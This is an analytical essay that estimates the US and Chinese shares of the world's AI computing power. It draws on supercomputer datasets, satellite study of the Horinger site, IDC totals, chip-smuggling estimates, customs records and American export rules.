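Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is not the same as comparing the United States with China, because Nvidia sells all over the world, Google and AMD also make American chips, and China has other suppliers besides Huawei. Comparing chips by arithmetic speed also understates the value of Huawei's chips to some buyers. Epoch estimates that Huawei's best chip sells for about half the price of Nvidia's B300, which would give both the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed is often the limit when a finished model is answering users. However, Huawei's less mature software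 makes its chips less valuable.

Satellite images of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia show more directly what China has built. Cottier and Bye used them to identify the cooling equipment on each building, then estimated how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. They judged that three of the four were running, based on signs of use such as water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of turning fans. They used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips the buildings were likely to contain.

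Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000–141,000). That is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, with a range of about 3% to 12%. The estimate could be well off because no outsider has seen which chips are installed. Cottier and Bye know of only two Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

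Chinese growth is still considerable. Horinger alone has about three-quarters as many H100-equivalents as Pilz and colleagues recorded for all of China in March 2025.

### American export rules

The forecast also depends on what the United States allows its companies to sell, and those rules have changed repeatedly. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, they could cite the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

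Sales to China then became easier. On December 8, 2025, according to MUFG, the government approved exports of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American AI chip it had yet cleared for China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap of half of a product's American sales, which Egan and Sanders tried to calculate, and a ban on diverting factory capacity from American customers.

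This weakens one of the paper's premises, that China couldn't import leading American chips. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if sales reached their limit of about 890,000 H200-equivalents, they would roughly equal Huawei's entire output for 2026. That would about double China's new supply, although the two sources together would still be less than a tenth of what Nvidia makes this year. Sales may have stayed well below the limit.

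In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again, this time for chips outside China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from November 19 exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

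"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to MUFG's figures, an H200 has 15,800 units and a B300 has 60,000, so about 760 H200s or 200 B300s reach the threshold. A cluster of that size would have been too small for the dataset of Pilz and colleagues in March 2025.

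The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, as an older license requirement did. In guidance at the end of May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that they still needed licenses for chips meant for customers with Chinese parent companies. The supercomputer dataset assigns chips to countries by location, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's share, but the new rule covers such companies. To see whether the rule works, officials will need figures on who uses the chips, and national totals based on location don't show that.

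## Checking the American and Chinese shares against missing data

The estimates that 75% of the computing power is located in the United States and 15% in China are right only if Pilz and colleagues found about the same fraction of it in both countries. They think they did, but Chinese machines are harder to count than American ones, and China was the only country for which they had a national total to check against.

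### What goes missing in China

When a Chinese announcement gives a performance figure without the precision, the machine can look twice as large as it is: 10¹⁸ operations per second is the peak performance of about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but of only about 500 at 8-bit. Other announcements give only the number of server racks, which Sanders and his co-authors couldn't easily convert into a number of chips.

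Chinese computing zones can contain several data center campuses, and some publish only one total for the whole zone. Because the authors counted only single campuses, they could exclude such a total from China's share even if it was accurate. They also left out 30,000 Nvidia H20s, probably owned by the AI company DeepSeek, because they weren't sure the chips were in one place. Each H20 has a seventh of an H100's speed, so these chips come to about 4,300 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the Chinese total.

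The gaps at the largest Chinese companies are much bigger, with coverage of about 3% for ByteDance and 0% for Tencent. The authors found two Tencent supercomputers but couldn't work out their performance or hardware. Coverage of Chinese companies may be somewhat better than these percentages suggest, because the percentages exclude machines for which the authors knew the performance but not the chip. Such machines are especially common in China.

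Chinese owners also have good reasons not to disclose their supercomputers. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often responded to Chinese supercomputer announcements with sanctions. It put companies such as Sugon and Phytium, and several national supercomputing centers, on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. The export controls on AI chips gave owners another reason, especially if they were using smuggled chips. The number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024.

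The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese figures in its charts of Epoch's data as "lower-bound estimates" because of the limited coverage and China's opacity. The Chinese and American totals are both lower bounds, so China's true share is above 15% only if the researchers missed a larger fraction of the computing power in China than elsewhere.

### Anonymous entries and rounded numbers

An outsider can't easily find out whether they did. Pilz and colleagues withhold their search method for China, though researchers can request it from Pilz, and leave out details that would identify the Chinese systems. Epoch also rounds its Chinese data to one significant figure, according to the website *US vs China*.

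Anyone who doubts the figure for Colossus can compare it with press reports and xAI's own statements. Outsiders can't look up the original announcement for an anonymous Chinese entry or see whether two such entries describe the same machine, so the main safeguard is the checking done by Epoch's own staff.

Rounding distorts the shares less. An entry rounded to 10,000 H100-equivalents could stand for anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000, but most of these errors cancel out over many systems. The paper's Chinese total of 110,000 has two significant figures, so the authors presumably added up the exact numbers. Adding up the rounded ones should give a slightly different answer.

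### What unequal coverage would do to the shares

China had 1.9 × 10²⁰ of the dataset's roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 16% before the paper's rounding. If *s* is China's share of the dataset, *c* the coverage in China and *w* the coverage in the rest of the world, then:

China's true share = (*s*/*c*) / (*s*/*c* + (1 − *s*)/*w*)

Only the ratio of *c* to *w* matters, so the shares are the same whether the data cover 10% of everything or 20%. They change when one country's coverage is at the top of the 10–20% range and the other's is at the bottom.

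| Coverage in China | Coverage elsewhere | China's true share | American true share | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | Same as in China | 16% | 76% | 4.8 times |
| 20% | 10% | 8.6% | 82% | 9.6 times |
| 10% | 20% | 27% | 65% | 2.4 times |

The United States stays ahead in all three cases. The two countries would be equal only if the authors had found American computing power almost five times as thoroughly as Chinese. China's share is much less certain and could be half the published figure or nearly twice that figure.

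### The check against IDC's totals

To measure how much of China's computing power their data covered, Pilz and colleagues compared it with estimates of the country's total 16-bit computing power from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC).

| End of year | Chinese systems in the dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC's total for China (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14% |
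| 2021 | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 2.60 × 10²⁰ | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

The authors conclude that growing secrecy in China did not harm their coverage, and the table supports this conclusion. Actual coverage was probably somewhat higher than it shows, because IDC's total includes computing power that wouldn't have met their definition of an AI supercomputer.

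Sanders and his co-authors also write that their Chinese coverage is similar to their American coverage, but the evidence for that is weaker. They couldn't find a reliable total for any other country. Their worldwide estimate counts chips, so an old A100 and a new H100 count the same, while the Chinese check measures performance. The two methods could give different results for the same machines.

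Taken at face value, the results suggest that the dataset's 15% share for China was too high. Coverage in China was 20% at the end of 2024, the top of the range for the whole dataset. If it was still 20% in March 2025 and the dataset covered 15% of the world's total, China's true share was about 12%. If worldwide coverage was only 10%, as the count of chips suggests, China's share was about 8%.

The IDC figures also show slower Chinese growth than the dataset does. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, Chinese performance in the dataset grew by a factor of 7.8, while IDC's total grew by a factor of 4.7. Most of the difference arose in 2024, when the dataset's Chinese total more than tripled and IDC's rose by about three-quarters, so much of the dataset's increase that year probably came from better coverage.

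Pilz and colleagues also looked for the machines used for the 25 largest Chinese training runs and found a plausible one for 16 of them, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because half of the 16 matches are unconfirmed, and six of those are for versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, which may have shared the same machines. For another four, the authors knew of the machine only from reports about the training run itself.

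### Was China's peak in 2022 real?

China's recorded share of about 40% at the start of 2022 might have been too high because the dataset included an unusually large fraction of China's machines. The IDC figures make that unlikely, because coverage of China was 12% at the end of 2021, slightly lower than a year before.

Sanders and co-authors may instead have missed an unusual amount outside China, and the IDC check can't rule that out. China's true share would have been only 20% if coverage outside China had been about 4.5%. That is very low, but the dataset covers less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and Google could already have had many of them by then.

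China's peak share also depends heavily on one machine. Sunway OceanLight, the leading system in the dataset in June 2021, had 5.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, almost a third of the Chinese total at the end of that year. Without it, China's share would have been about 31%, nine points lower. Nobody has shown that OceanLight should be left out, but the share is imprecise if it depends this much on one machine.

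China's later decline is easier to believe. Chinese coverage rose from 12% to 20% between 2021 and 2024, so the recorded share should have fallen more slowly than the true share. If coverage elsewhere stayed at 12%, China's true share fell from 40% to about 10%, while the paper reports a fall to 15%.

### Adding the smuggled chips

The AI Chip Owners figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000–1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. The AI Chip Owners data also can't fill the gaps for ByteDance and Tencent, because Epoch AI groups the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland Chinese customers into a single category.

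Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first tracks chips leaving legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through another company. In the indictment, they explicitly place only $510 million worth of servers in China, though they say most of the servers that other company ordered went there. In the second case, Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that had imported at least 136,000.

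Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for unreported smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10–80% (a footnote gives 10–60%). The 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This scaling is the weakest step, since no one can directly measure undetected smuggling. The median result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

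The second estimate starts from the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000.

The two medians are close, which is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent because five of the reported cases appear in both. Other researchers' results don't provide much independent support either. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 builds on Grunewald and Fist's CNAS study of smuggling in 2024, and Epoch took much of its gray-market method from the same study. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

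Manufacturers sold smuggled chips like any others, so the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents already includes them, under other owners. China's legal purchases and domestic production come to about 1.1 million. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share from just over 5% to about 9%, and using the low and high ends of Epoch's confidence interval raises it to about 7% and 14%. At the high end, more than half of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

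Smuggling could also affect the IDC check. If IDC's total left out smuggled chips entirely, adding Epoch's median estimate of 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 would lower the dataset's coverage of China from 20% to about 17%.

### Following chips through customs

In October 2026 Epoch AI released AI Chip Imports, a database that uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. Epoch found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

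The method relies on the concentration of one manufacturing step in Taiwan. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that almost all advanced AI chips go there for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Most buyers elsewhere therefore have to import the chips, and the shipments appear in trade statistics even if the owner never announces a supercomputer. 何 also reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips by number. If so, the average chip in China does about half as much computing as the average chip elsewhere. The article wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.

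Customs records are less reliable when chips move on from the first country that imports them. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials but has much less reason to hide it from Chinese ones, which would explain why the missing servers appear only in China's records. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. These can't simply be added to the smuggling estimate, which may already include some of them.

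The main estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Location of known systems, by 16-bit performance | 75% | 15% |
| The same systems in H100-equivalents | Location, mostly by 8-bit performance | about 80% | about 10% |
| AI Chip Owners, end of 2025 | Compute owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | no comparable figure | just over 5% |
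| AI Chip Owners plus smuggling | The same, with Epoch's median for smuggled chips | no comparable figure | about 9% |
| AI Chip Imports, October 2026 | Location of compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The three estimates of China's share agree fairly well. The supercomputer dataset gives about 10% in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch uses in its later work. The ownership data give about 9%, including smuggled chips, and the customs figure is about 10%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the dates differ and the smuggling estimate is very uncertain. But a true Chinese share of 27%, the highest in the coverage example, looks very unlikely.

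The larger disagreement is over countries other than the United States and China, which together account for about 10% in the supercomputer dataset and 18% in the customs data. Pilz and colleagues warn that their searches may have missed systems announced in languages other than English and Chinese, which would make the American and Chinese shares too high. Part of the difference could also come from data centers built since March 2025, or from chips that a third country imported and then re-exported.

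### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The estimates in the table all count chips by location or ownership, so they exclude foreign chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Epoch's smuggling estimate also excludes rented chips, because such rentals were generally legal as of April 2026, subject to restrictions on the customer and the use. The American rule of November 2026 has since limited the supply of chips for large rentals.

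ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including rented capacity. It finds that most of China's supply comes from domestic companies and foreign clouds. An eighth of 20 million H100-equivalents is 2.5 million. Subtracting Epoch's figures for chips owned in China, 1.1 million legal and 660,000 smuggled, leaves roughly 700,000 for rentals. Using ChinaTalk's lower smuggling estimate instead leaves about 900,000. Both results are rough, because the two organizations may count domestic chips differently. Still, they suggest that Chinese companies rent about as much foreign compute as they smuggle, or somewhat more.

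The Megaspeed case shows how easily one company's chips can be counted toward different countries. Epoch AI treats the missing chips, about 50,000 of them, as possibly smuggled, so it counts some of them in its estimate for China. The 86,000 that Nvidia found count toward the countries where they are located, even if every customer using them is Chinese.
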